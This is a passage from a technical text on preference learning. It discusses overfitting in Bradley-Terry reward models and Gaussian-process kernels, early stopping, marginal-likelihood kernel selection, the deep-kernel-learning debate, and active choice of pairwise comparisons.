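A computer never reaches an infinite utility, so what matters in practice is how the fit behaves on the way there. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, answered this for logistic loss without a penalty. If some linear function fits every label, then after t steps of gradient descent the weights are approximately

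ŵ · ln t,

where ŵ is the widest-margin solution that a support vector machine would find. The same holds for a kernel model, because its utility is linear in the kernel's features. The direction of the weights determines the ranking, and it settles down. Their length determines the confidence, and it keeps growing, very slowly. Raising the smallest training difference from 5 to 10 takes about 150 times as many steps.

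The loss on the training pairs falls like 1/t. Ranking accuracy on held-out pairs can keep improving as the solution's direction approaches the one with the widest margin. But if the limiting solution misranks even one held-out pair, the loss on that pair grows in proportion to ln t, and eventually the total held-out loss does too.

Soudry and colleagues observed this in an image-recognition network trained for 4,000 passes over its data:

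| Passes over the data | Training error | Held-out error | Held-out log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | 12.4% | 0.52 |
| 200 | 0.6% | 11.1% | 0.77 |
| 2,000 | 0% | 8.92% | 1.01 |
| 4,000 | 0% | 8.9% | 1.18 |

They advise developers to decide when to stop training based on held-out errors rather than held-out loss. This is sensible if only the ranking matters, but it is bad advice for anyone who will use the probabilities, unless they then divide all the scores by a constant chosen on held-out data. This rescaling corrects much of the overconfidence without changing any ranking.

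The theorem covers linear models. According to *Position* (2026), an essay on how to do machine-learning research, Lyu and Li (2020) extended it to a class of deep networks, whose margins also kept growing on image data after the training error reached zero.

The evidence on training reward models for more than one pass over the data is mostly favourable. One pass is customary, but *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark of how often a reward model gives the correct answer the highest score, reports that eight of the eighteen best models in its comparison of newly trained ones had two. The extra training did not inherently hurt the chatbots later trained with these models. The benchmark mainly measures ranking, so a worse log loss could easily go unnoticed.

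*SoliReward* (2025) trained reward models for generated video with and without pairs labelled as ties. The two versions had similar accuracy, but the one without ties, a plain Bradley-Terry model, scored good samples further apart and gave worse results when used to train a video generator. This fits Ford's theorem. In the usual models of ties, a tie becomes ever less likely as the difference in scores grows, so an observed tie limits the difference in both directions, much as two contradictory verdicts on the same pair would.

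Zhu and colleagues' results on language models fit less well. They trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on a public dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. So that the true preference probabilities were known, they replaced the human labels with choices drawn at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities of a 6-billion-parameter reward model. Standard training began to overfit after one to two passes. Test accuracy also dropped significantly on these dialogues, though not on a second dataset, of summaries. So accuracy can also fall when the labels are noisy.

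### Capacity without counting parameters

How much a kernel model overfits depends on the number of directions in its function space along which the comparisons influence the fit more than the penalty does. Overfitting can't be predicted from the number of weights, which equals the number of comparisons, or from the dimension of the function space, which may be infinite.

Let γ₁, γ₂, … be the eigenvalues of the pair Gram matrix K. Each one gives the prior variance along one independent combination of the m utility differences. The *effective dimension* is

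γ₁/(γ₁ + λ) + γ₂/(γ₂ + λ) + …,

which counts a direction as nearly 1 if its variance is far above λ and as nearly 0 if it is far below. The information gain, ½ ln det(I + K/λ), adds up ½ ln(1 + γⱼ/λ) instead. It is always at least half the effective dimension.

If Alice compares 15 and 19 °C twenty times, K has a single nonzero eigenvalue, 34.6. With λ = 1, the effective dimension is 0.97 and the information gain is 1.8. If she instead compares twenty unrelated pairs, each with prior variance 2, the effective dimension is 13.3 and the information gain is 11 at the same λ. Both models have twenty weights, but the second can fit many more patterns of answers.

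The information gain also gives a bound on the loss for new comparisons. Suppose a model predicts each comparison before seeing its outcome, using the average over its current posterior, and then updates. Whatever the outcomes are, its total log loss is at most

min J + ½ ln det(I + K/(4λ)),

where J is the objective of kernel logistic regression, the training loss plus (λ/2)‖f‖². Kakade, Seeger and Foster proved a bound of this kind in 2005.

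The proof starts with the chain rule of probability, which makes the total loss of the successive predictions equal to minus the logarithm of the marginal likelihood. For any distribution Q over utilities, this total is at most the training loss averaged over Q plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence of Q from the prior. The proof takes Q to be a normal distribution centred on some f, with covariance (λK⁻¹ + I/4)⁻¹ for the m utility differences. (A limiting argument covers the case where K isn't invertible.) The curvature of the logistic loss never exceeds 1/4, so the average loss under Q exceeds the loss at f by at most one eighth of the total variance. The variance terms cancel, leaving J(f) and the information gain.

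If the comparisons are independent draws from one population, the bound divided by m is an upper limit on the expected log loss on a new comparison, averaged over training sets of size 0 to m − 1. So the model generalises well if some utility with a modest norm fits the data and the information gain is small compared with m.

With 10,000 comparisons, λ = 1 and a linear kernel that spreads a prior variance of 2 evenly over ten features, the last term of the bound is about 31, or 0.003 per comparison. For 10,000 unrelated pairs with the same prior variance, the term is 2,027, or 0.2 per comparison. The bound is then no better than the 0.69 we would get by giving every outcome a probability of 1/2, as it should be, since nothing learned from one pair carries over to another.

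The kernel affects how fast the information gain can grow. Kayal and colleagues list the rates for the worst possible choice of T comparisons and note that the pair kernel has the same rate as the item kernel it is built from. The Matérn kernels in the table resemble the squared-exponential but allow rougher functions. Their parameter ν sets the smoothness, and d is the number of features.

| Kernel | Growth of the largest information gain | Effect of ten times as many comparisons |
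|---|---|---|
| Linear | d · log T | adds about 1.2 per feature |
| Squared-exponential | a power of log T | a modest increase when d is small |
| Matérn, ν = 1.5, one feature | T^(1/4), up to logarithms | multiplies it by about 1.8 |
| Matérn, ν = 1.5, 32 features | T^(32/35), up to logarithms | multiplies it by about 8 |

The last row, with 32 features, is the least encouraging. That is the number of features describing each restaurant in Kayal and colleagues' Yelp experiment, and at that size a rough kernel's capacity grows almost as fast as the dataset. The squared-exponential rate doesn't help much either, because the power of the logarithm rises with d. These are worst cases. Real texts cluster, so the gain for an actual dataset can be far smaller, and anyone who has the Gram matrix can compute it.

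By this reasoning, a larger reward model doesn't necessarily overfit more. *RewardBench 2* found that larger reward models rank better, but they also start from better language models, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of size.

### Stopping early as a penalty

In the first pass over the data, every comparison is new to the model, so each training step follows an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the loss on new data. A gap between training and test loss can appear only once comparisons start to repeat. This explains why one pass is a natural place to stop, but not why stopping early resembles adding a penalty to the loss.

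For a single win we can compare the two exactly. Let v be the prior variance of the utility difference. Under gradient descent with very small steps, starting from zero, the difference z grows at the rate v(1 − σ(z)). Solving this equation gives

z + e^z = 1 + vt

after training time t. The penalised fit instead satisfies z(1 + e^z) = v/λ. With v = 2 and λ = 1/t:

| Training time t | Difference from stopping at t | Difference from the penalty λ = 1/t |
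|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 2.90 | 2.13 |
| 100 | 5.28 | 3.91 |

Training ten times as long is roughly like dividing the penalty by ten. With many related comparisons, this match holds along each direction separately. When the utility differences are small, the logistic loss is close to a quadratic with curvature 1/4. Along a direction with eigenvalue γ, gradient descent covers a fraction 1 − e^(−γt/4) of the distance to the quadratic's minimum after training time t, and the penalised fit covers γ/(γ + 4λ). With λ = 1/t, these fractions are 9.5 and 9.1 per cent if γt/4 is 0.1, and almost 100 and 91 per cent if it is 10. Both methods learn the directions with large eigenvalues and mostly ignore those with small ones, but early stopping separates the two groups more sharply.

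This equivalence applies to plain gradient descent. Most developers train reward models with Adam or a related optimizer, which adapts the step size for each parameter. Soudry and colleagues show an example in which Adam approaches a solution other than the widest-margin one, so stopping it early corresponds to a different, less familiar penalty.

Zhu and colleagues analyse the extreme case of a single gradient descent step. If all options start with equal scores, this step gives each a score proportional to its wins minus its losses. Suppose that, in their three-option example, option 1 beats option 2 in 731 of their 1,000 comparisons and loses its only comparison with option 3. The net wins are then 461, −462 and 1, so option 1 scores highest. With a kernel, the first step scores an item by its total similarity to the winners minus its total similarity to the losers.

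This penalty is very strong, and it can favor answers that appear in more comparisons. An answer that wins 60 of 100 comparisons gets 20 points, while one that wins 9 of 10 gets only 8. The distortion is small if most answers appear equally often, as in typical language-model data.

Their remedy, iterative data smoothing, is meant to preserve this caution during longer training. After each pass, the program replaces each label with a weighted average of the old label and the model's current prediction. The scores for frequent pairs reach the right values before their labels have moved much, while the labels for rare pairs drift to one half before the scores have moved. The result resembles the shrinkage table above, with score differences that are small after one comparison and close to the data after many.

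In Zhu and colleagues' experiments on dialogues, with a weight of 0.7 on the prediction, the test loss kept falling after standard training had begun to overfit. The program also restored the best checkpoint on validation data at the end of each pass, which may account for part of the improvement. The method still needs a stopping point, because they prove that every option ends up with the same score if the smoothing continues until nothing changes. With a kernel penalty, the minimum of the penalised loss is the solution we want, so we can run the optimiser for as long as we like.

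### When fitting the noise does no harm

Many large networks fit noisy labels perfectly and still predict well, a phenomenon known as *benign overfitting*. This contrasts with the discussion so far, which suggests that a model should not fit such labels perfectly. If benign overfitting is common in preference learning, penalties and early stopping may be largely unnecessary.

Whether it happens depends on where the kernel puts the noise. Take 1,000 comparisons between a long and a short answer, with no answer appearing twice, and suppose judges choose the long one 80 per cent of the time. Let each utility difference be the sum of two parts with prior variance 1, a taste for length that all pairs share and a private part that belongs to one pair. The widest-margin solution must give every observed winner a lead of at least 1. If the shared part is g, the private parts have to supply 1 − g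 for the 800 ordinary results and 1 + g for the 200 upsets. Minimising the squared norm,

g² + 800(1 − g)² + 200(1 + g)²,

gives g = 0.60. The model reproduces all 1,000 labels, noise included. For new answers the private parts are zero, and it ranks the long answer first, which is right 80 per cent of the time. No model could rank these pairs better.

Alice's kernel, by contrast, has no private part. The smoothest utility with values −1, 1 and 1 at 15, 19 and 20 °C is 0.74 at 21 °C. If noise flips the last value to −1, the utility at 21 °C falls to −2.4. The error is larger at 21 °C, which she never tried, than at 20 °C, where the label is wrong, because the model can only fit the noise by changing sharply between neighbouring temperatures.

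Bartlett, Long, Lugosi and Tsigler (2020) gave precise conditions under which linear regression can fit noisy measurements exactly without harming its predictions. It can do so if the kernel has few strong directions compared with the number of measurements, and a long tail of weak directions that are similar in strength and far outnumber the measurements. The noise then spreads over so many weak directions that almost none of it affects the prediction for a new item. A squared-exponential kernel on a line has no such tail because its eigenvalues fall too fast. A language model's features have thousands of dimensions, so a long tail is plausible there, and the good rankings after two passes in *RewardBench 2* are consistent with one. But accuracy dropped on Zhu and colleagues' dialogues, so we can't assume that overfitting will be harmless.

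In any case, the objection is only about ranking. With logistic loss and noisy labels, benign overfitting cannot extend to the probabilities if training continues indefinitely. In the example with long and short answers, one new label in five contradicts even the best ranking, and gradient descent keeps enlarging all the differences. By the time the smallest training difference is 10, the shared part is 6. The model then gives the long answer a 99.8 per cent chance of being preferred. The model's accuracy is unchanged, but its log loss on new pairs is 1.20, compared with 0.50 for always predicting 80 per cent. Anyone who relies on the probabilities or the size of the scores therefore still needs a penalty or early stopping.

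### What a network can enlarge and a fixed kernel cannot

A reward model's score is r = w·h(x), where h(x) is the language model's final hidden state and w is the weights of the last layer. If h is frozen during training, this is a kernel model with k(x, x') = h(x)·h(x'), and a penalty on w is a penalty on the function norm. If h is trainable, training can double h and halve w, which leaves the scores unchanged but reduces the penalty on w by three quarters. Penalising the last layer alone therefore won't keep the scores small.

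Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, attribute overfitting in Bradley-Terry reward models mainly to an excessive spread in the lengths of the hidden states. They add a penalty when the scores in a training batch don't sum to zero, which discourages extreme outliers. This method beat plain Bradley-Terry training on new responses to familiar prompts, on new prompts, on responses from language models absent from the training data, and on new prompts and new models together. In a larger experiment, it improved accuracy on difficult comparisons by more than 5 per cent.

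Penalizing the sum of the winner's and loser's scores is a weaker constraint than penalizing a function norm. Scores of 10 and −10 sum to zero, so the penalty doesn't directly limit the difference between them.

A fixed kernel also limits how much the score can change between similar items. For any utility f,

|f(x) − f(x')| ≤ ‖f‖ · √(k(x, x) + k(x', x') − 2k(x, x')).

If a text and its paraphrase each have variance 1 and a kernel value of 0.99 with each other, their utilities can differ by at most 0.14 times the utility function's norm. Reward models have no such limit. *reWordBench* (2025) reports that small changes of wording that preserve meaning can substantially degrade even strong reward models. Training with a penalty on the score difference between an original and its paraphrase made the models more robust, including to kinds of rewording not covered in training. The penalty directly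 imposes on chosen pairs of texts the smoothness that a suitable kernel would impose everywhere.

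## Choosing the kernel from the data

A kernel prevents overfitting only if it gives high values to the right pairs of items. If a kernel based on shared words has the value 0.99 for two answers that differ only by the word "not", it keeps their utilities close together, even if one answer is right and the other wrong. If the same kernel has the value 0.2 for a text and a thorough paraphrase, their utilities can differ about nine times as much, so the kernel only weakly ties together the utilities we most need it to keep close. A badly chosen length-scale causes the same two errors. Nobody knows in advance how quickly Alice's taste changes with temperature, so users usually estimate the length-scale from the comparisons, most often by maximising the marginal likelihood.

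### The marginal likelihood

The marginal likelihood, also called the evidence, is the probability of the observed comparisons averaged over all the utilities the prior allows. Suppose Alice compares 19 with 15 °C and then 20 with 16 °C, and the noise in each utility difference has variance 1. The arcsine rule gives the probability of her answers under three length-scales:

| Length-scale | Warmer room both times | Warmer room, then cooler room |
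|---|---|---|
| 0.5 °C | 0.264 | 0.236 |
| 2 °C | 0.335 | 0.165 |
| 20 °C | 0.256 | 0.244 |

With a length-scale of half a degree, the two questions are almost unrelated. With a length-scale of 20 °C, the prior allows so little change over four degrees that noise determines both answers. The middle value makes matching answers more likely, so they are evidence for it. Because the probabilities of the four outcomes must sum to one, it also makes conflicting answers less likely, so those are evidence against it. Statisticians call this trade-off the Bayesian Occam's razor.

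With many comparisons there is no closed formula, and Chu and Ghahramani use the Laplace approximation:

P(comparisons) ≈ exp(−S(f_MAP)) · |I + ΣΛ|^(−1/2).

The first factor measures how well the utilities at the peak fit the judge's choices. It is the likelihood of those choices, reduced by the penalty on the norm. The second factor is the volume of the posterior divided by the volume of the prior. It is small when the comparisons rule out most of what the prior allowed, so it penalises flexible kernels. Its negative logarithm is the information gain from the previous section, with each comparison weighted by its curvature.

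In the three-item example, where item 1 beat item 0 once, the likelihood at the peak is 0.666, the norm penalty multiplies it by 0.889, and the volume factor is 0.839. The product, 0.497, approximates the marginal likelihood, which is exactly 0.5 under any kernel because the prior treats the two items alike. So a single comparison contains no information about the kernel or the noise.

With a noise variance of 0.01, the exact value is still 0.5, but the Laplace formula gives 0.38. Anyone who maximised the Laplace value would therefore choose the noisier setting, although the data give no reason to. The cause is the same skewness that made the Laplace predictions too cautious for consistent judges.

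### Comparison with cross-validation

Cross-validation instead fits the model to part of the comparisons and measures its log loss on the rest. The marginal likelihood also scores predictions, but it scores them one comparison at a time, each given the comparisons before it. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, point out that the first predictions count as much as the last. A model with a vague prior that learns quickly can therefore have a low marginal likelihood and still predict well after it has been fitted to the data. Five-fold cross-validation scores only predictions from models fitted to four fifths of the data.

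Lotfi and colleagues propose a compromise, the conditional marginal likelihood, which omits the early predictions. They don't expect it to prevent overfitting, because the optimiser still fits the remaining predictions.

The main advantage of the marginal likelihood is that it has a gradient with respect to every kernel setting and needs no held-out data. Chu and Ghahramani tuned the two settings of their support vector machine by five-fold cross-validation on a grid of 130 combinations, which takes 650 fits. A grid with seven values for each of 13 length-scales would have 97 billion combinations.

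Cross-validation tests predictions directly, but the user has to hold out the right comparisons. If every held-out pair consists of items that also appear in training, the test doesn't measure performance on new items. For chatbot answers, the user would have to hold out whole prompts.

### One length-scale per feature

When items have several features, the kernel can have a separate length-scale for each:

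k(x, x') = exp(−½ Σⱼ κⱼ(xⱼ − x'ⱼ)²).

If κⱼ is zero, feature j has no effect on the utility. Fitting the κⱼ by marginal likelihood is called automatic relevance determination (ARD). Chu and Ghahramani tested ARD on the same five regression datasets they used for their single-length-scale kernel. The table gives the average percentage of test pairs ordered wrongly, with the standard deviation over 20 draws. The last column is the change in the average divided by its standard error, treating the draws as independent.

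| Dataset | Features | Training pairs | One length-scale | One per feature | Change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyrimidines | 27 | 100 | 14.43 ± 2.02 | 16.56 ± 1.76 | +3.6 |
| Triazines | 60 | 300 | 17.78 ± 0.97 | 18.26 ± 1.45 | +1.2 |
| MachineCpu | 6 | 500 | 12.12 ± 1.49 | 12.86 ± 0.71 | +2.0 |
| BostonHouse | 13 | 700 | 12.85 ± 0.46 | 10.44 ± 0.64 | −13.7 |
| Abalone | 10 | 1,000 | 17.29 ± 0.38 | 17.35 ± 0.38 | +0.5 |

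The improvement on Boston Housing is far larger than the spread. On Pyrimidines, ARD raised the error by 2.1 points, only slightly more than the standard deviation between draws. A user with a single set of 100 comparisons might well find ARD better, with a chance of about one in five if the two errors were independent and normal. The average over 20 draws is much more precise, and a gap of 3.6 standard errors is unlikely to be chance, although the draws reuse the same items and so aren't fully independent. Chu and Ghahramani call the two kernels comparable on every dataset except Boston Housing, but that seems too generous to ARD on Pyrimidines.

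The single-length-scale kernel is the special case of ARD in which all the κⱼ are equal. The best ARD setting therefore has at least as high a marginal likelihood, but the fitted ARD kernel predicted worse on Pyrimidines. Either maximizing the marginal likelihood led to overfitting or the search stopped at a poor local peak, and we can't tell which from the published numbers. Cross-validation might not have detected the difference, because an error rate of 15 per cent estimated from 100 held-out predictions has a standard error of 3.6 points, which is larger than the gap between the two kernels.

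A year earlier, Qi, Minka and colleagues (2004) had observed this kind of overfitting in *Predictive Automatic Relevance Determination by Expectation Propagation*. They generated 30 training points with 200 features, of which 10 mattered, and fitted a linear classifier with the probit link. As the optimisation ran, the marginal likelihood kept rising while the test error fell and then rose. The training error was zero throughout, so it did not reveal the overfitting.

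The result was the same on leukaemia data with 7,129 gene measurements per patient. Maximising the marginal likelihood kept about 3 genes and misclassified 3.86 of 36 test patients on average. Stopping at the lowest estimated leave-one-out error kept about 514 genes and misclassified 2.80.

This result applies almost directly to preferences, because their classifier becomes the probit preference model with a linear kernel when the input is the difference between two items' features. Qi and colleagues also explain why ARD usually overfits only mildly. If each feature is either on or off, choosing among d features can take in at most d bits of information from the data. For Pyrimidines that is 27 bits, against at most 100 bits in the comparisons, so the overfitting could be noticeable but not catastrophic. This limit does not apply to a kernel with thousands of continuous settings.

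Even when ARD predicts well, its length-scales may mean little. Cai (2026), in *Sparsity by Default*, a survey of ARD in regression, notes that two runs can make nearly identical predictions with visibly different length-scales. *Isotropic Gaussian Processes Improve Vanilla Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions* (2026) reports that the fitted values can also differ substantially between two standard optimisers. A developer therefore shouldn't rely on a single fit to tell whether judges care about length or politeness.

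### Deep kernels

Raw features such as pixels or word counts rarely make a good measure of similarity, whatever the length-scales. Deep kernel learning therefore passes each item x through a neural network g and uses k(g(x), g(x')) as the kernel. The original method treats the network's weights as kernel settings and learns all the settings together by maximising the marginal likelihood. Its developers wrote in 2016 that this would calibrate the model's complexity automatically, without regularisation or cross-validation.

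Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, argue that it can overfit more than ordinary network training. Their theory covers regression, where the data are N numerical measurements y with normal noise. If C is the Gram matrix plus the noise variance on its diagonal, the log marginal likelihood is, up to a constant,

−½ yᵀC⁻¹y − ½ ln|C|.

The first term measures the fit to the data and the second penalises complexity. If C is multiplied by a scale s, which is normally one of the fitted settings, the derivative with respect to s is zero at s = yᵀC⁻¹y/N. The first term then equals −N/2 for every kernel, so any remaining difference between two fully trained kernels must come from the determinant. Ober and colleagues conclude that training mainly shrinks the determinant, and that a flexible network can do this by making all the data points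 highly correlated, even unrelated ones.

The first test used 200 points along a line. In all five runs the fit term settled near −100, as the theory predicts. The fitted curve was jagged and extrapolated wildly, and the correlation between almost any two inputs was close to 1. The same network trained on squared error overfitted less.

They then compared five methods on standard regression datasets. The table gives the average log-likelihood on test data, where higher is better. "Full" means every training step used all the data, and "batches" means each step used a small random sample.

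| Dataset | Ordinary Gaussian process | Network, full | Deep kernel, full | Network, batches | Deep kernel, batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | −0.33 | −132.41 | −67.55 | −5.61 | −1.12 |
| Energy | 0.15 | −0.04 | −2.63 | 0.62 | 1.22 |
| Kin40K | 0.33 | 1.17 | 1.33 | 1.51 | 1.73 |
| Power | 0.07 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Protein | −1.00 | −1.09 | −1.86 | −1.14 | −1.29 |

With full-data training, the deep kernel did worse than the plain network on three of the five datasets. Compared with small-batch training, full-data training gave the deep kernel a higher marginal likelihood (or, for the larger datasets, a higher lower bound on it) but a lower test score on every dataset except Kin40K. This is more damaging to the method's rationale than the comparison with the plain network. On Boston, the log marginal likelihood per point was 2.47 with full data and 0.47 with batches.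 Ober and colleagues credit the method's good results elsewhere to the random noise of small batches rather than to the marginal likelihood.

Their image experiments support this. They pretrained a network to estimate age from photographs of faces, then tuned it as a deep kernel. Doubling the batch size from 100 to 200 raised the bound on the marginal likelihood from 1.03 to 1.43 but lowered the test log-likelihood from −4.74 to −10.43. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, increasing the batch size from 100 to 500 lowered the test log-likelihood from −1.13 to −1.45. A deep kernel with its pretrained network frozen scored −1.07 at a batch size of 500. Averaging over many sampled sets of network weights also helped, with a score of −1.11 on CIFAR-10 against −1.89 for a plain network averaged the same way.

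### The 2025 response

The method's four developers replied in Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*. They accept the calculation but reject the conclusion. The best scale s is not a fixed number, because it depends on the kernel and the data. If we write Ĉ for the matrix before scaling and substitute the best s, training minimises

(N/2) ln(yᵀĈ⁻¹y/N) + ½ ln|Ĉ|.

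The first term measures fit, so the data still constrain every kernel setting. A very long length-scale makes all points nearly identical and the determinant tiny, so if the determinant alone decided the choice, every ordinary Gaussian process would end up fitting something close to a straight line, which doesn't happen in practice.

The algebra is right, and a small example shows how far it goes. Take ten items, five with target +1 and five with target −1, and noise at one hundredth of the signal variance. We can compare three kernels by the expression above:

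| Kernel | Fit term | Determinant term | Sum (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items unrelated | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0 |
| All items identical | 23.0 | −19.6 | 3.5 |
| Items identical if their targets match | −8.1 | −16.8 | −24.9 |

The second kernel behaves like one with a very long length-scale. It has the smallest determinant, but its fit term rises by more than the determinant term falls, as Wilson and colleagues argue. The third kernel lowers both terms. A sufficiently flexible network can produce it by mapping the two groups of items to two distant points, even if the targets came from coin flips. As the noise setting shrinks, the sum of the two terms falls without limit.

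The two sides therefore disagree only about whether the fit term still constrains the kernel once a network computes the features. Ober and colleagues recognized that shrinking the scale "would compromise the data fit", but they assumed that a flexible enough network could shrink the determinant without worsening the fit. That assumption is false for a single length-scale but true for a network that can sort the training items by their targets. Their account of the mechanism is too simple, since the fit term matters throughout, but the response doesn't undermine their experiments and reports no new ones.

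The two groups disagree less in practice than the titles suggest. The clearest failures in the 2021 paper come from training the whole network on all the data at once. Wilson and colleagues defend a wider set of procedures, including weight decay and pretraining a network, then either freezing or tuning it. They agree that the marginal likelihood can overfit and that averaging over network weights could help, but they maintain, citing other studies, that full-data training regularly works well, even on small datasets. Weight decay alone is not a reliable fix, since Ober and colleagues already used a small amount of it in the regression experiments above.

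Wilson and colleagues also recommend the conditional marginal likelihood. In Lotfi and colleagues' tests, it improved deep kernels most when data were scarce, and the advantage disappeared as the training set grew.

Users of deep kernels still take precautions against the network merging distinct inputs. *Meta-Learning Theory-Informed Inductive Biases using Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes* (2025) reports that training across many tasks did not reliably prevent this, and credits a different training objective with helping. *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026) instead constrains the network to better preserve distances between inputs.

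### From measurements to comparisons

Ober and colleagues' calculation does not apply to preferences, because the probit and logistic likelihoods have no fit term that settles at −N/2. In regression the marginal likelihood can grow without limit, but with preferences it is the probability of a list of outcomes and can never exceed one half. This is because the prior gives f and −f the same density, so the observed outcomes and their exact reversal are equally probable.

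Even with that ceiling, a network can overfit badly. Given 100 comparisons in which no answer appears twice, it could send every winner to one point and every loser to another, so that the model treats the data as one item beating another 100 times. If the utility difference has the same variance as the noise, the marginal likelihood is exactly 1/101, and it approaches one half as the prior variance grows. A kernel that treats the pairs as unrelated has a marginal likelihood of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, about 10⁻³⁰. If the judge had flipped a coin each time, the kernel that treats the pairs as unrelated would be the right one, but maximising the marginal likelihood would still choose the network's kernel.

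Conflicting judgments of the same pair would lower the first kernel's score, but typical language-model data contain few of them. Freezing the network before fitting the kernel removes almost all of the danger, because only a few settings are left to fit.

None of these deep-kernel experiments used pairwise comparisons. The nearest evidence comes from image classification, where Ober and colleagues found the same dependence on batch size but acknowledged that their theory didn't directly apply. A deep preference kernel can memorise its training comparisons and still have a high marginal likelihood, but this work didn't test how often that happens in ordinary training, with small batches and a pretrained language model.

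## Choosing which comparisons to ask for

A program that chooses which comparisons to ask for depends on its uncertainty estimates. If the posterior variance is too low where data are scarce, the program will never ask for comparisons there, and if it is too high where data are plentiful, the program will waste the judge's time on comparisons it can already predict. Choosing comparisons is therefore a practical test of the variances, because a program with accurate variances should need fewer comparisons than one that picks pairs at random.

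### How much one answer can reveal

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a question that the judge answers one way with probability p, it is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 bit at 50 per cent and 0.08 bits at 99 per cent. Houlsby and colleagues look for the pair whose answer y will, on average, most reduce the entropy H(f) of the utility. Computing that reduction directly is awkward. A program would have to refit the model for both possible answers to every candidate question, and the entropy of a function with infinitely many values is poorly defined.

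The way out is that the expected reduction is symmetric in f and y:

H(f) − H(f | y) = H(y) − H(y | f),

because both sides equal H(f) + H(y) − H(f, y). The right-hand side involves only the entropy of a yes-or-no answer. To compute it, we average the predicted probability over the posterior and take the entropy of that average, then subtract the average of the entropies. One fitted posterior is enough to score every candidate pair.

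After Alice's twenty evenly split comparisons of 15 and 19 °C, a probit model with a noise variance of 1 in each utility difference gives a 50 per cent probability that she prefers 19 to 15 °C, and the same probability that she prefers 35 to 27 °C. The first utility difference has a posterior variance of only 0.075, so posterior draws within one standard deviation of the mean imply probabilities between 39 and 61 per cent. The second keeps its prior variance of 2 because both temperatures are far from any she has judged, so draws one standard deviation from the mean imply 8 or 92 per cent. Individual draws for the second pair therefore usually give a fairly clear prediction, but they differ on which temperature she prefers.

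For the probit link, Houlsby and colleagues approximate h(Φ(g)) by the bell curve exp(−g²/(π ln 2)), with an error below 0.003 bits. If the utility difference has mean μ and variance V, the criterion becomes

h( Φ(μ/√(V + 1)) ) − C/√(V + C²) · exp( −μ²/(2(V + C²)) ), with C² = (π ln 2)/2 ≈ 1.09.

It gives 0.03 bits for comparing 19 °C with 15 °C and 0.41 bits for comparing 35 °C with 27 °C. A rule based only on the entropy of the prediction would score both comparisons at exactly 1 bit.

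Choosing pairs by the variance of the utility difference has another flaw. Of the two pairs compared 100 times each, this rule would again select the one that split 99 to 1, even though, under the information criterion, another answer about either pair is worth less than a hundredth of a bit.

The choice of posterior approximation matters more for choosing comparisons than it did for ranking. Houlsby and colleagues used extensive simulation on a cancer-classification dataset to measure the information in each chosen question. With a Laplace posterior, the chosen question carried 42 per cent less information than the best one available, compared with 8 per cent less under expectation propagation. The bell-curve approximation reduced the information by only 0.2 per cent.

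To test preference learning, they turned three regression datasets into comparisons, as Chu and Ghahramani had done, and let each method pick pairs from a fixed pool. They report significant gains over random choice. In one of the three tests the criterion started badly, and they suspect that the fixed kernel settings overfitted the first few comparisons. Their remedy is to pick the first pairs at random and then tune the kernel. The simulated judge made no errors, so these tests could hardly show the criterion's main advantage, which is avoiding pairs on which the judge is undecided. That advantage did appear in an artificial classification task with a block of noisy points on the class boundary, where the entropy-only rule performed poorly.

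### Teaching a robot to play mini-golf

In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) applied the same criterion to a robot arm that plays a variant of mini-golf with eight targets. The robot demonstrates two shots and the user picks the better one. A Gaussian process with the probit link learns the user's utility as a function of two features, the shot's speed and angle. A linear utility would need many more features, such as the distance to each target, because it can only rise or fall steadily with speed and angle.

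Eight targets can be ranked in 40,320 ways, and each comparison gives at most one bit of information, so no method can identify an arbitrary ranking with certainty in fewer than 16 comparisons. Bıyık and colleagues conclude from simulations and tests with human users that their method learns utilities from less data than the alternatives they tried.

One detail of their model interferes with the choice of questions. To remove the free constant, they set the utility of an arbitrary reference shot x̄ to zero and use the kernel

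k(x, x') − k(x, x̄)k(x', x̄),

where k is squared-exponential. They argue that this adds no assumption, since any utility can be shifted to be zero at x̄. That is true of the functions, but the new kernel also changes how uncertain the utility differences are. Under k, two dissimilar shots have a difference with variance 2. If one of them is the reference shot, the new kernel reduces this to 1, and with a noise variance of 1 the information in the comparison drops from 0.41 to 0.28 bits. The program will therefore tend to avoid questions about a shot that somebody picked arbitrarily. Using the covariance of f(x) − f(x̄) as the kernel would also fix the constant, and it would leave every utility difference as it was.

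### Looking only for the best item

Often the goal is only to find the best item, not to learn the whole utility function. If Alice wants a comfortable room, whether she prefers 5 °C to 8 °C is irrelevant. Preferential Bayesian optimisation chooses comparisons to find the best item quickly. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2023) tested both aims. A variant built for optimisation came closest to the best robot trajectory when data were very limited. The original method took much more computing time and did better, if at all, only after many questions.

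A popular rule for this purpose, which *DT-PBO* uses, scores a pair by the expected utility of its better item. If the two estimates differ by d and the utility difference has standard deviation s, the score is

μ(b) + d·Φ(d/s) + s·φ(d/s), where d = μ(a) − μ(b).

The table compares this rule with the information criterion on three invented pairs, again with a noise variance of 1.

| Pair | Estimated utilities | Standard deviation of the difference | Information, bits | Expected utility of the better item |
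|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two good items, often compared | 1 and 1 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Two unexplored items | 0 and 0 | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| One good item, one unexplored | 1 and 0 | 1.22 | 0.30 | 1.14 |

The information criterion picks the two unexplored items. The optimisation rule ranks that pair last and picks a good item and an unexplored one instead.

Theorists usually judge such algorithms by their regret. If x* is the best item and the program compares x with x', that comparison adds

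½ · [P(x* beats x) + P(x* beats x') − 1]

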